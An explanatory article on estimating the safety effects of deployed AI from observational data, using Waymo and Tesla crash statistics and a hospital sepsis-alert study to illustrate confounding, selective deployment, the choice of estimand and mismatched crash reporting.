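# Estimating the real-world safety effect of AI deployments from observational data

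## What a safety effect is, and why it needs a comparison

The safety effect of an AI deployment is the difference between the harm that occurred with the AI in use and the harm that would have occurred without it. Whether driverless taxis prevent injuries and whether hospital warning software prevents deaths are both questions about safety effects. A randomized trial is the most direct way to measure a safety effect, because chance decides who gets the AI, so the two groups differ only by luck and by the AI itself. Companies and hospitals seldom deploy AI that way, so most of the evidence is observational, meaning that somebody chose where to use the AI for their own reasons and researchers looked afterwards for something to compare it with. Epidemiologists, economists and traffic-safety researchers have developed many methods for making such comparisons, and they know a good deal about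 how each one goes wrong.

Robotaxis provide the largest body of data. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles. By the company's count, they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

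The hospital case is smaller. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER, a program that reads electronic health records and warns a nurse when a patient seems to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Two emergency departments at UC San Diego switched it on in December 2022. Over the next five months, 9.5% of their sepsis patients died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to the earlier records had forecast 11.4%, and the researchers estimated that this difference amounted to 22 fewer deaths.

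In both cases, one number describes what happened with the AI in use. The other (3.77 crashes, 11.4% of patients) is an estimate of what would have happened without it, if people had driven the same trips or the same patients had been treated without the alert. Nearly all disputes about the safety of deployed AI are about this estimate.

### Potential outcomes

For any unit that could get the AI or go without it, such as a patient, a taxi trip or a city, statisticians write Y(1) for the harm the unit suffers with the AI and Y(0) for the harm it suffers without it. These are the unit's potential outcomes, and its safety effect is Y(1) − Y(0), which is negative when the AI prevents harm. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a standard textbook, starts from individual effects of this kind and then moves on to averages.

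We can observe each unit's outcome under only one of the possible treatments. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient named Joyce, who would live four more years on standard treatment but one more year after a new operation. If her doctors choose the standard treatment, they see her live four years but never learn that she would have lived only one after the operation.

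Since nobody can recover individual effects, researchers aim for averages. The average that matters most for a deployment is the average effect on the treated, where "treated" means the units that actually got the AI:

average effect on the treated = E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 1]

E stands for an average, and A = 1 marks the units that got the AI. The quantity applies only to the streets and patients the AI has reached, and the effect may differ elsewhere. Waymo notes, for instance, that its current cities get no appreciable snow.

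Anyone with good records can compute the first term. No records contain the second, because it is the harm that AI-treated units would have suffered untreated. The only way to fill the gap is to borrow a number from units that really did go without, E[Y(0) | A = 0], and some algebra shows what the borrowing costs:

observed difference = average effect on the treated + (E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0])

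The bracketed term is the gap between the two groups that would have existed without the deployment. Suppose a hospital puts an alert on a ward where 8% of patients would have died without it, and compares that ward with another where 12% die. Even if the alert does nothing, the ward with the alert has four fewer deaths per hundred patients, and the bracketed term accounts for the whole difference.

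Randomization makes the bracket zero on average. Statisticians then call the groups exchangeable, which the UC Davis course notes *Randomized Experiments* equate with no confounding. Without randomization, a researcher has to argue that the bracket is small. For the effect on the treated, this only means arguing that the comparison group shows what harm the treated group would have suffered without the AI. How the comparison group would have fared with the AI doesn't matter.

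### Exposure, rates and confounding

Harm accumulates with activity, so a count of crashes or deaths means little by itself. Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as Waymo's 271.3 million miles or the 1,152 sepsis patients treated after COMPOSER went live. A rate is harm divided by exposure. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles corresponds to about 182 crashes (182 / 271.3 = 0.67). A rate ratio is the rate with the AI divided by the benchmark rate, which is the harm rate of a comparison group. Waymo's benchmark rate is 3.77, so its rate ratio is 0.67 / 3.77 = 0.18, or "82% lower".

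Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that crash counts need a denominator, such as miles driven. A fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash, so its count can rise even as its driving improves. Missing mileage data limits research. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports on automated vehicles, but it gives no crash rates because not every operator publishes its mileage.

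A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved an estimate. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the same study. For 182 crashes in 271.3 million miles, that interval is about 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles. It accounts only for chance, so if the benchmark is wrong, more miles will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

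Confounding is the main source of error in benchmark comparisons. It occurs when some factor affects both whether the AI is used and how much harm occurs. One obvious factor is the city. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A robotaxi in Phoenix that drove exactly as well as the average human there would look 71% safer if compared with San Francisco's human drivers, even though its true effect would be zero. Waymo avoids this mistake by using local benchmarks and weighting them by where its cars drive. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the hour because the public mileage data are annual averages.

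### Three effects that share a name

Two studies can both report a "safety effect" but measure different things. The exact quantity a study tries to estimate is its estimand, which specifies whose harm is counted, over what exposure, and compared with what. Claims about deployed AI tend not to distinguish between three estimands, which can be called the replacement effect, the availability effect and the total effect.

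The replacement effect is the effect of replacing one human-driven mile with an AI-driven mile, or one unaided decision with an aided one. Waymo's 82% is an estimate of this effect. *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) defines a clinical counterpart, the value of a decision-making tool, as the expected outcome under the AI-supported rule relative to a reference rule.

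The availability effect is the effect of making a tool available in an organisation, whether or not staff use it. The British TRICORDER trial shows how much this can differ from the effect among users. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 general practices either to receive an AI stethoscope with training or to continue as usual. They measured new diagnoses of heart failure, so a higher rate was the hoped-for result. After a year, the practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Yet patients examined with the device had nearly twice as many new diagnoses as patients who were not, according to the investigators' own account, Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help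 diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*.

The investigators' explanation is that too many doctors did not use the device consistently, which fits the trial's figures. The practices recorded 12,725 examinations among 701,933 registered patients, so under 2% of patients were examined even if nobody was examined twice. If those patients were at ordinary risk, doubling their diagnoses would raise the practices' total by about 2%, which is at the top of the trial's interval. But the same figures also fit a device that adds nothing and that doctors use when they already suspect heart failure. The randomized comparison cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

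A study's main result can depend on which comparison it reports first. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, pointed out that a conference presentation of TRICORDER the previous August had used the comparison by actual use, while the journal paper led with the comparison by random assignment. The trial had finished before either, and only the analysis changed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends making the comparison by assignment (intention-to-treat) the primary result and using the effect among people who comply with their assignment as a check. COMPOSER's 1.9 points are also closer to an effect of availability than an effect of use, since the study counted all sepsis patients in the two departments, including any whose nurse dismissed the alert.

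The total effect is the change in all the harm in a city or a hospital system. It depends on the replacement effect and on how much activity the AI adds or displaces. For robotaxis, let r be the rate ratio, and let s be the number of human-driven miles that disappear for each robotaxi mile. If one unit is the harm per human-driven mile, each robotaxi mile adds r units of harm and removes s units, so total harm falls only if s is larger than r.

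Waymo is wrong to argue that its service would increase crashes overall only if it raised total vehicle mileage by more than 80%, which the company considers unrealistic. The 80% applies to Waymo's own miles, so crashes increase if more than about 80% of those miles are extra driving rather than replacements for human driving. Suppose robotaxis drive 100 million miles a year in a city that had 10 billion human-driven miles, and they crash at 0.18 times the human rate. The benefit is gone once 82 million of the robotaxi miles are extra driving, which raises the city's traffic by 0.8%.

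Some robotaxi miles replace no other travel because the car is empty. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, analysed 86 million Waymo miles in California and found a passenger aboard for only about 54%. In human ride-hailing, more than 40% of miles are empty, by an estimate that Abdelhalim cites. It is also unknown what robotaxi riders would otherwise have done. When UC Davis researchers surveyed users of human-driven ride-hailing in California in 2018 and 2019, about 47% of trips had replaced transit, carpooling, walking or cycling, and another 5.8% would not have happened without ride-hailing. The remaining 47% or so replaced other car trips.

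The table applies the formula to these figures, once with Waymo's ratio of 0.18 and once for a hypothetical robotaxi that halves the crash rate. It shows the change in citywide injury crashes per million robotaxi miles.

| What riders would otherwise have done | Human-driven miles removed per robotaxi mile | Change at ratio 0.18 | Change at ratio 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taken a human-driven ride-hail car | 0.90 | −2.7 | −1.5 |
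| Driven themselves | 0.54 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| The 2018–2019 ride-hailing mix | 0.25 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Taken a train, or stayed at home | 0 | +0.7 | +1.9 |

These rough estimates ignore the danger people face while walking or cycling and any effect of extra traffic on other drivers. Still, the headline comparison implies 3.1 crashes avoided per million miles, and that figure falls by about nine tenths with the ride-hailing mix. The hypothetical robotaxi makes the city more dangerous even though it is twice as safe as a human driver on every mile.

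Nobody has good data on which row is closest to the truth. Streetsblog NYC (2026), an advocacy outlet hostile to car traffic, reported that, according to Uber documents, Uber use went up in cities that Waymo entered. That would hint at little replacement, but Uber use might have grown even faster without Waymo, and we can't check this from the documents as reported.

Human ride-hailing is the nearest precedent, and economists disagree about whether it raises or lowers traffic deaths. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) compared US cities by when ride-hailing arrived and found that its arrival was associated with about 3% more traffic deaths and with more driving. The increases were larger where people had previously relied on public transport. Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis, in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, used Uber's own trip records to estimate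 that ride-hailing had cut US traffic deaths by 4.0%. The abstract of a later version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), gives 5.4% in the areas where it operates. Anderson and Davis make a strong case that arrival dates are a poor measure of exposure, because whether Uber was available in a place explained less than 3% of the local variation in how much people used it. When they used arrival dates themselves, their estimates were inconsistent and statistically insignificant.

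A similar problem arises in hospitals. Boussina and colleagues did not evaluate how the sepsis alert affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they did not need. In a department with 1,000 sepsis patients and 20,000 others, cutting the sepsis death rate by 1.9 percentage points would save 19 people. But if distraction and needless treatment raised the death rate among the others by 0.1 percentage points, 20 more of them would die.

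### Why randomized trials are rare

Robotaxi operators choose their own markets and have little commercial reason to randomize which city they enter next. Randomizing single trips would be easier, since an app could assign each request at random to a robotaxi or a human-driven car. But at Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, the trial would need about 220 million miles in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate. It would also measure only the replacement effect. Estimating the total effect requires comparing whole cities, and Waymo's published comparison covers only five areas.

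In hospitals the obstacle is more often habit. Staff tend to introduce an alert everywhere at once, as an improvement to routine care. UC San Diego did this, and Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that it left them without comparison data from the same period. Another obstacle is that AI systems keep changing through updates, while many existing trial guidelines assume a fixed intervention, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes. The paper nevertheless calls random assignment the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available. Where a trial is infeasible, it asks for the strongest substitute design, with the assumptions stated explicitly.

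TRICORDER is one of several exceptions. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes another trial, which randomized 120 primary care teams with 22,641 patients to AI-read heart tracings or usual care. The teams with the AI diagnosed a weak heartbeat in 2.1% of patients, against 1.6% in the other teams. Both trials counted diagnoses, which are far more common than deaths, so they needed far fewer patients than a trial counting deaths would. Boussina and colleagues cite a randomized trial of a sepsis prediction algorithm, with 142 patients, that did report fewer deaths.

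## Selective deployment and selective use

Without randomization, people choose where and when to use AI, and their choices are usually related to risk. Selective deployment is the use of AI in places, times, organisations or cases chosen for reasons related to risk. It makes the bracketed term in the earlier equation, E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0], different from zero. Choices unrelated to risk don't have this effect. If a hospital picked wards for its alert in alphabetical order, the order would probably have nothing to do with how sick the patients were. But a choice can be related to risk even if nobody was thinking about risk when making it. A hospital may buy an alert simply because it has money, and hospitals with money may have lower death rates anyway.

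Selection occurs at four levels. Companies decide the roads, hours and weather in which their AI will operate. They also choose which cities to deploy it in, and hospitals decide whether to buy it. Drivers and clinicians choose the individual miles and patients for which they use it. Finally, operators expand, pause or end their deployments, which determines whose results are available to analyse.

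### How an AI with no effect can look 53% safer

Suppose a city has a safe district, where human drivers crash once per million miles, and a dangerous district, where they crash five times per million miles. Humans drive half their miles in each, so their overall rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.0. A robotaxi company's cars crash as often as humans do in each district, so their true effect is zero. But the company drives 90% of its miles in the safe district, so its overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Since 1.4 / 3.0 = 0.47, the robotaxis appear to crash 53% less than humans.

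Reversing the mix reverses the error. The table also includes robotaxis that do have an effect, which is the same in both districts.

| Robotaxi miles in the safe district | True effect | Robotaxi crashes per million miles | Crude comparison with 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | none | 1.4 | 53% fewer |
| 90% | twice as many crashes | 2.8 | 7% fewer |
| 10% | none | 4.6 | 53% more |
| 10% | half as many crashes | 2.3 | 23% fewer |

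So a robotaxi that doubles the danger on every street can still look slightly safer than a human, and one that halves it can lose more than half of its apparent benefit. When the AI changes the crash rate by the same proportion everywhere, the arithmetic is simple:

crude rate ratio = true rate ratio × mix factor

The mix factor is the human crash rate on the AI's mix of miles divided by the human crash rate on the humans' own mix. In the first row it is 1.4 / 3.0, or 0.47.

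Comparing the two kinds of driver district by district helps correct the error, as does reweighting the human benchmark to match the AI's mix of miles (standardization, covered in the section on adjusted robotaxi benchmarks). More driving alone would not correct it.

### Roads, hours and weather

The operational design domain of an automated vehicle is the set of roads, areas, speeds and weather in which its maker lets it drive. In mid-2024, Waymo's domain covered nearly all ordinary streets with speed limits up to 50 miles per hour, but no freeways. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), a study by Waymo researchers, reports that the cars also stayed out of the worst fog, rain and blowing sand.

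They calculated the mix factor from real crash and traffic records. In San Francisco it was below 1 at first, because Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles there in the Sunset, a neighbourhood where humans crash less than in the rest of the city. A comparison with the county average therefore made Waymo look safer than it was. The factor rose above 1 after the service spread to the busier northeast. Over all the San Francisco miles up to June 2024 it was 1.38, because human drivers had 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles across the county but would have had 8.08 if they had driven where Waymo drove. Over that whole period, a comparison with the county average made Waymo look less safe than it was.

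Waymo's cars also drove more at riskier times of day. They did 40.5% of their San Francisco miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Using 2016 traffic data, Chen and colleagues estimated that this difference raised the appropriate benchmark by 5% for injury crashes and by 16% for crashes with an airbag deployment.

Waymo avoids some weather that humans drive in, which biases the comparison in its favour, and nobody has records of how many miles humans drive in those conditions. The error is probably small in Waymo's present cities. If 2% of human miles were in such weather, and humans crashed four times as often per mile in it, the benchmark crash rate would be 6% too high. The error could be much larger in a city with long winters.

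### Which hospitals adopt, and which ones check

In 2025, about two-thirds of US hospitals used predictive AI, which scores patients for risks such as sepsis. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) compared users and non-users in a national survey. With other recorded characteristics held constant, hospitals in a multi-hospital system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI. Customers of Epic, the leading vendor of electronic records, were 21 points more likely to use it. Hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6 points less likely.

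In 2024, 86% of hospitals in a system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones, according to unadjusted figures from ONC, the federal office for health information technology. This difference could bias a comparison of death rates between users and non-users in either direction. Hospitals in large systems may have more staff and better equipment, which would lower their death rates with or without AI, but they may also receive the sickest patients.

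Hospitals also differ in whether they evaluate their predictive models. In the 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals with such models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to an analysis led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to do both. Practice has since improved, and by 2024, 71% were checking all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias, according to ONC.

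A thorough accuracy check doesn't measure a tool's effect on safety, because an alert can predict sepsis perfectly without preventing any deaths if nurses ignore it. Measuring an effect on deaths takes data staff and statisticians, so published estimates are likely to come from places like UC San Diego, where Boussina and colleagues studied COMPOSER. If a tool works better where specialists can tune it, those estimates will overstate the benefit at a small rural hospital that buys it off the shelf.

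The surveys also have a selection problem, because only about half of hospitals respond. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that nonrespondents were more often small, rural and independent, and reweighted the responses to compensate. Reweighting corrects only for the differences they could measure.

### Operators that quit

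Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ended driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars and 41 for Cruise's. They could calculate a crash rate for Waymo, which publishes its mileage, but not for Cruise. Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers.

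Without the missing mileage, we can't tell whether Cruise crashed more or less often than human drivers. Cruise had 32 crashes in San Francisco. At the 2023 human rate for the wider urban area, 2.72 crashes per million miles, it would have matched human drivers if it had driven about 12 million miles there. At the county rate that Chen and colleagues calculated, it would have matched them at 5.5 million miles.

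When failed operators drop out of the data, the remaining ones look better than the whole group did, even if luck alone decided which ones failed. Suppose many companies each drive a million miles at exactly the human rate of three crashes per million. A regulator shuts down every company that has five or more crashes, about 18% of them. The remaining companies average 2.4 crashes, 21% below the human rate, although none of them drives any better than a human. Including the miles and crashes of the closed companies brings the average back to 3.0. In practice the companies that fail may also be worse drivers, and then leaving them out distorts the average more.

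Teoh and colleagues say their results may not hold for companies other than Waymo. That matters to a city deciding whether to license a newcomer, which could turn out like Waymo, like Cruise, or like Uber, whose self-driving programme shut down after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Hospital evidence probably has the same gap, since a hospital that switches off a disappointing alert has little reason to write a paper about it.

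### What an adjustment needs

Every method of correcting for selective deployment compares AI cases with similar non-AI cases, and it needs two things to be true. One is that researchers have recorded all the relevant factors. Among cases with the same recorded characteristics X, those with and without the AI must have had the same average risk to begin with:

E[Y(0) | A = 1, X] = E[Y(0) | A = 0, X]

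No data can confirm this, because Y(0) is never observed for the AI cases. Researchers can only calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the answer, as a later section does.

The other requirement is overlap, meaning that comparable cases must exist both with and without the AI. If robotaxis never drive in snow, any estimate of how often they would crash in snow is a guess, no matter how much data exists from dry streets. For this reason, Lin and colleagues argue that the conditions of deployment are an essential part of a safety claim.

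Even if robotaxis don't drive in snow, researchers can still estimate the safety effect on the miles they did drive. This requires comparable human driving for every kind of mile the robotaxis drove. Human snow miles have no robotaxi counterpart, so researchers just have to exclude them, and the crashes on them, from the benchmark.

Overlap can also fail because almost everybody has the AI. This is worse, because it removes the comparison group for the treated cases. According to ONC, 96% of hospitals with more than 400 beds used predictive AI in 2024. Its sample included 284 such hospitals, so only about a dozen were available for comparison as large hospitals without predictive AI.

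Meeting one of the two requirements makes the other harder to meet. When a researcher matches hospitals on size, then system membership, then records vendor, each added characteristic makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but it also leaves fewer non-users in each group. Among large hospitals that belong to a system and use Epic, there may be no non-users at all.

### Drivers who choose when to switch it on

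Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Drivers choose when to use it, and mostly use it where driving is easy. In January 2017 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, announced that airbag crashes had dropped by almost 40% in Teslas after the company installed Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim*, a replication that used data obtained through a lawsuit, found problems in the mileage records and rejected the conclusion.

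Starting in 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures that showed, on average, 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than in Teslas driven manually with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) asked how much of this difference was due to road type. An MIT study of a small group of cars, most of them Teslas, had found that drivers did 93% of their Autopilot miles and 30% of their manual miles on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, which Goodall treated as freeways. Tesla did not publish crashes by road type, so he used a ratio from a project that had filmed about 3,500 American drivers in their own cars and found that they crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them.

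His adjustment is the mix factor again. If the freeway crash rate is 1:

- Autopilot's mix of miles gives 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07
- the manual mix gives 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The mix factor is 1.07 / 1.71 = 0.63, so an Autopilot that had no effect on crashes would still have shown 37% fewer of them. Dividing the observed ratio of 0.57 by 0.63 gives 0.90, or 10% fewer crashes with Autopilot. The adjusted quarterly figures ranged from 32% fewer crashes with Autopilot to 9% more.

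The 10% also depends heavily on the borrowed ratio. Tesla counts a crash when an airbag or similar restraint deploys. Goodall used a broader class of severe and police-reportable crashes, which he judged the closest match. Airbag crashes alone, of which the filmed drivers had only about nine, were slightly less common off freeways than on them. But according to Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), Tesla's recent benchmark has 2.97 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them, and Tesla says it took this split from its own manually driven cars. The table repeats Goodall's calculation with each ratio.

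| Crash rate off freeways, relative to freeways | Source of the ratio | Crashes expected from road mix alone | Left over for Autopilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | Filmed drivers, airbag crashes | 7% more | 47% fewer |
| 2.0 | Filmed drivers, severe and police-reportable crashes | 37% fewer | 10% fewer |
| 3.0 | Tesla's manually driven cars, 2025 | 52% fewer | 18% more |

The benefit disappears once the ratio passes about 2.3, and the data aren't good enough to determine whether the ratio was above or below that. The bottom row still doesn't prove that Autopilot was dangerous, because the cars are years apart and Tesla's definition of a highway is unclear.

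Goodall also adjusted for age. Tesla owners were concentrated between 50 and 70, and few were under 25, the age group that crashes most. Reweighting Tesla's crash rates to match the age mix of all US licensed drivers raised them by about 11%. He only had ages for owners in general, so the adjustment affects the comparison of Teslas with the public but not the comparison of Autopilot with manual driving. He had no data on weather or traffic. Drivers also often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, so the human handles some of the riskiest moments.

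In January 2023, Tesla changed the comparison group by replacing its two manual categories, with and without active safety features, with a single one, and it revised the old figures. Goodall's *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) compares the two versions. For the first quarter of 2021, the old reports gave 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 for manual driving with active safety features, a 51% reduction. After the revision, the figures were 21.6 and 101.6, a 79% reduction. The new manual rate was almost the same as the old one for cars without active safety features. Goodall could not find out why, and the match is strange because emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive in a Tesla, so nearly all manual miles should have had it.

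### Tesla's comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Tesla now sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also handles city streets but still requires an attentive driver. In 2026 its safety page listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the system on, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, according to The Next Web. That is 88% fewer collisions per mile. Tesla calculates the US average by dividing national mileage by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car was towed. A car can be towed without an airbag having deployed, so the two figures count different crashes.

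Tesla's older cars give a rough idea of how much of the 88% is unrelated to automation. Teslas without active safety features had 250 major collisions in about 214 million miles of manual driving, or one per 855,000 miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). That rate is 23% below the US average, and safer drivers, safer roads or the mismatch in counting must explain the difference.

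Philip Koopman, an independent analyst of automated-vehicle safety, had made a similar point about the November 2025 edition. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that new cars have, so he thinks the fair comparison is with a Tesla that has active safety features and a human driving. On Tesla's figures that cuts the advantage to about 1.8 times. Koopman also objects that:

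- owners probably use the system on easier miles, and it reportedly switches off in sun glare, which is hard for humans too
- people who pay for it may be different drivers from people who don't
- Tesla counts a crash against the system only if it was on within five seconds of the impact, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds
- the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them.

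He concludes that the report says nothing useful about the system's practical safety.

Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, part of the evidence it assembled for European regulators, offers a better comparison. It sets the system against manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, on four types of road in North America in 2025. Major collision rates were 69% lower on arterial roads, 50% lower on urban collector roads, 40% lower on local streets and, according to EVwire's figures from the dashboard, 44.7% lower on highways. Road type also matters less than it did for Autopilot, since drivers did 63% of their self-driving miles and 46% of their manual miles on highways. With Tesla's crash rate about three times as high off highways as on them, that difference alone would produce only a 17% reduction.

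This answers Koopman's complaint about old cars and much of the one about roads, but not the one about easy miles. Tesla says that it cannot control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it warns of "potential selection effects", though on its public safety page it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable". If a fifth of manual highway miles were five times as dangerous as the rest, and drivers never used the system on them, a system with no effect would show a 44% reduction. A hidden factor would have to be much stronger to explain the arterial result. The cars may also differ, because the self-driving group includes only those with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the definition of the manual group has no such limit.

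Tesla's first European figures, for April to July 2026, count driving with and without the system only from the day each country approved it, and only in Teslas with active safety features, according to zecar. This accounts for differences between countries and seasons, but drivers still choose when to switch the system on. Outsiders can't check how much that choice affects the figures, because Tesla redacts relevant details from the crash reports it files with the US regulator. Koopman says no other company does this to the same extent.

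## Counting the same harm on both sides

Even when the AI and the humans face exactly the same risks, a comparison can go wrong if the two sides record harm differently. Federal files for July 2021 to December 2024 list 372 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars on public roads over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Police records for the same urban areas show 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers, so the robotaxis seem to crash 83% more often. Teoh and colleagues started from the same federal files but put Waymo's rate 68% below the human one, solely because they counted fewer of the 372 crashes.

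### What companies report and what police record

The Standing General Order, a federal order, has required companies to report crashes involving driving automation since 2021. It defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. Companies must also report crashes that their vehicle contributed to, or allegedly contributed to, without touching anything. The requirement applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, and an unverified complaint is enough to require a report. Until June 2025, the order set no minimum amount of damage for reporting. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour.

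Police databases contain only the crashes that police know about. The property-damage threshold for police reports is $1,000 in California and Texas but $300 in Arizona, so a $500 scrape can count against a human driver in Phoenix but not in San Francisco. The databases usually leave out parking lots and driveways. Drivers also fail to report many crashes that they should. In a 2023 study for NHTSA, Blincoe and colleagues estimated that about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police.

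The company side changed on June 16, 2025, when NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect. Companies have five days to report a driverless-car crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They report other crashes monthly, but now only if:

- they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000
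- the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or
- the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or object.

This removes many reports of minor knocks to stationary robotaxis. NHTSA made the change because such reports seldom helped its investigations. Reports per mile will be lower after the change even if the cars drive no better. The mix of reported crashes will also change. In the sample that Teoh and colleagues studied, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 68 of 736 crashes, or 9%. Of the others, 528 were too minor for a police report. If the new rule had removed all 528, which is an extreme case, the striking share would have risen to 33% with no change in driving.

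The new rule may also affect Waymo's injury count. Waymo says that companies must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, but the amended text doesn't require this. If a driver bumps a stationary robotaxi, does less than $1,000 of damage and complains of a sore neck without going to hospital, the crash doesn't meet the criteria for a five-day or monthly report. Waymo drove more than four-fifths of its 271.3 million miles in 2025 or 2026, so the gap could matter, but it probably doesn't change the conclusion. Waymo lists 88 rear-end crashes with injuries. If another 88 had gone unreported because of the rule, Waymo's injury rate would still be 74% below its benchmark, compared with the published 82%.

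In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for defects and says it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency declined to require companies to report mileage, although it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

### Adding the crashes that drivers don't report

Researchers can correct the mismatch by raising the human count to include unreported crashes or by limiting the robotaxi count to crashes that the police would have heard about.

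Waymo adjusts its benchmark for unreported injury crashes. If 32% go unreported, the remaining 68% are reported, so dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68 gives the full rate. Waymo's adjusted benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which implies a police-reported rate of about 2.56. The table shows how Waymo's own rate of 0.67 compares under other assumptions.

| Share of human injury crashes unreported | Human benchmark per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
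| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.56 | 74% |
| 32% (Waymo's choice) | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% |

The adjustment adds about eight percentage points to the headline reduction, most of which remains without it. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities and that it has no straightforward way to calculate the estimate's margin of error.

The coding by Teoh and colleagues is a rough check on the 32%. They judged that 40 of the 95 automated-vehicle injury crashes in their sample (42%) were too minor for a reasonable person to have reported. By that standard, 32% is not too generous to Waymo. But the two figures come from different kinds of crash, and people may be quicker to allege an injury when the other party is a large company.

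Waymo does not correct the human benchmarks for airbag crashes or serious-injury crashes for underreporting, because nobody has estimated how often airbag crashes go unreported. If drivers fail to report some of them, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

Waymo also excludes crashes in which its car made no contact or was legally parked. It does this to match police databases, which don't list a vehicle that nothing touched and treat a parked car as an object. This makes the two sides comparable, but if a robotaxi brakes oddly and two other cars collide as a result, the crash doesn't count against it. The human benchmark omits the equivalent crashes, and nobody knows whether robotaxis cause more or fewer of them per mile than people do.

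### Reading every crash report

Teoh and colleagues, working for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), narrowed the robotaxi data instead. They started with 1,692 federal records, many of which were updates or duplicates. The duplicates arose because General Motors and Cruise both reported some crashes, while Waymo and the contractor that employed its test drivers both reported others. Removing the updates and duplicates left 977 incidents.

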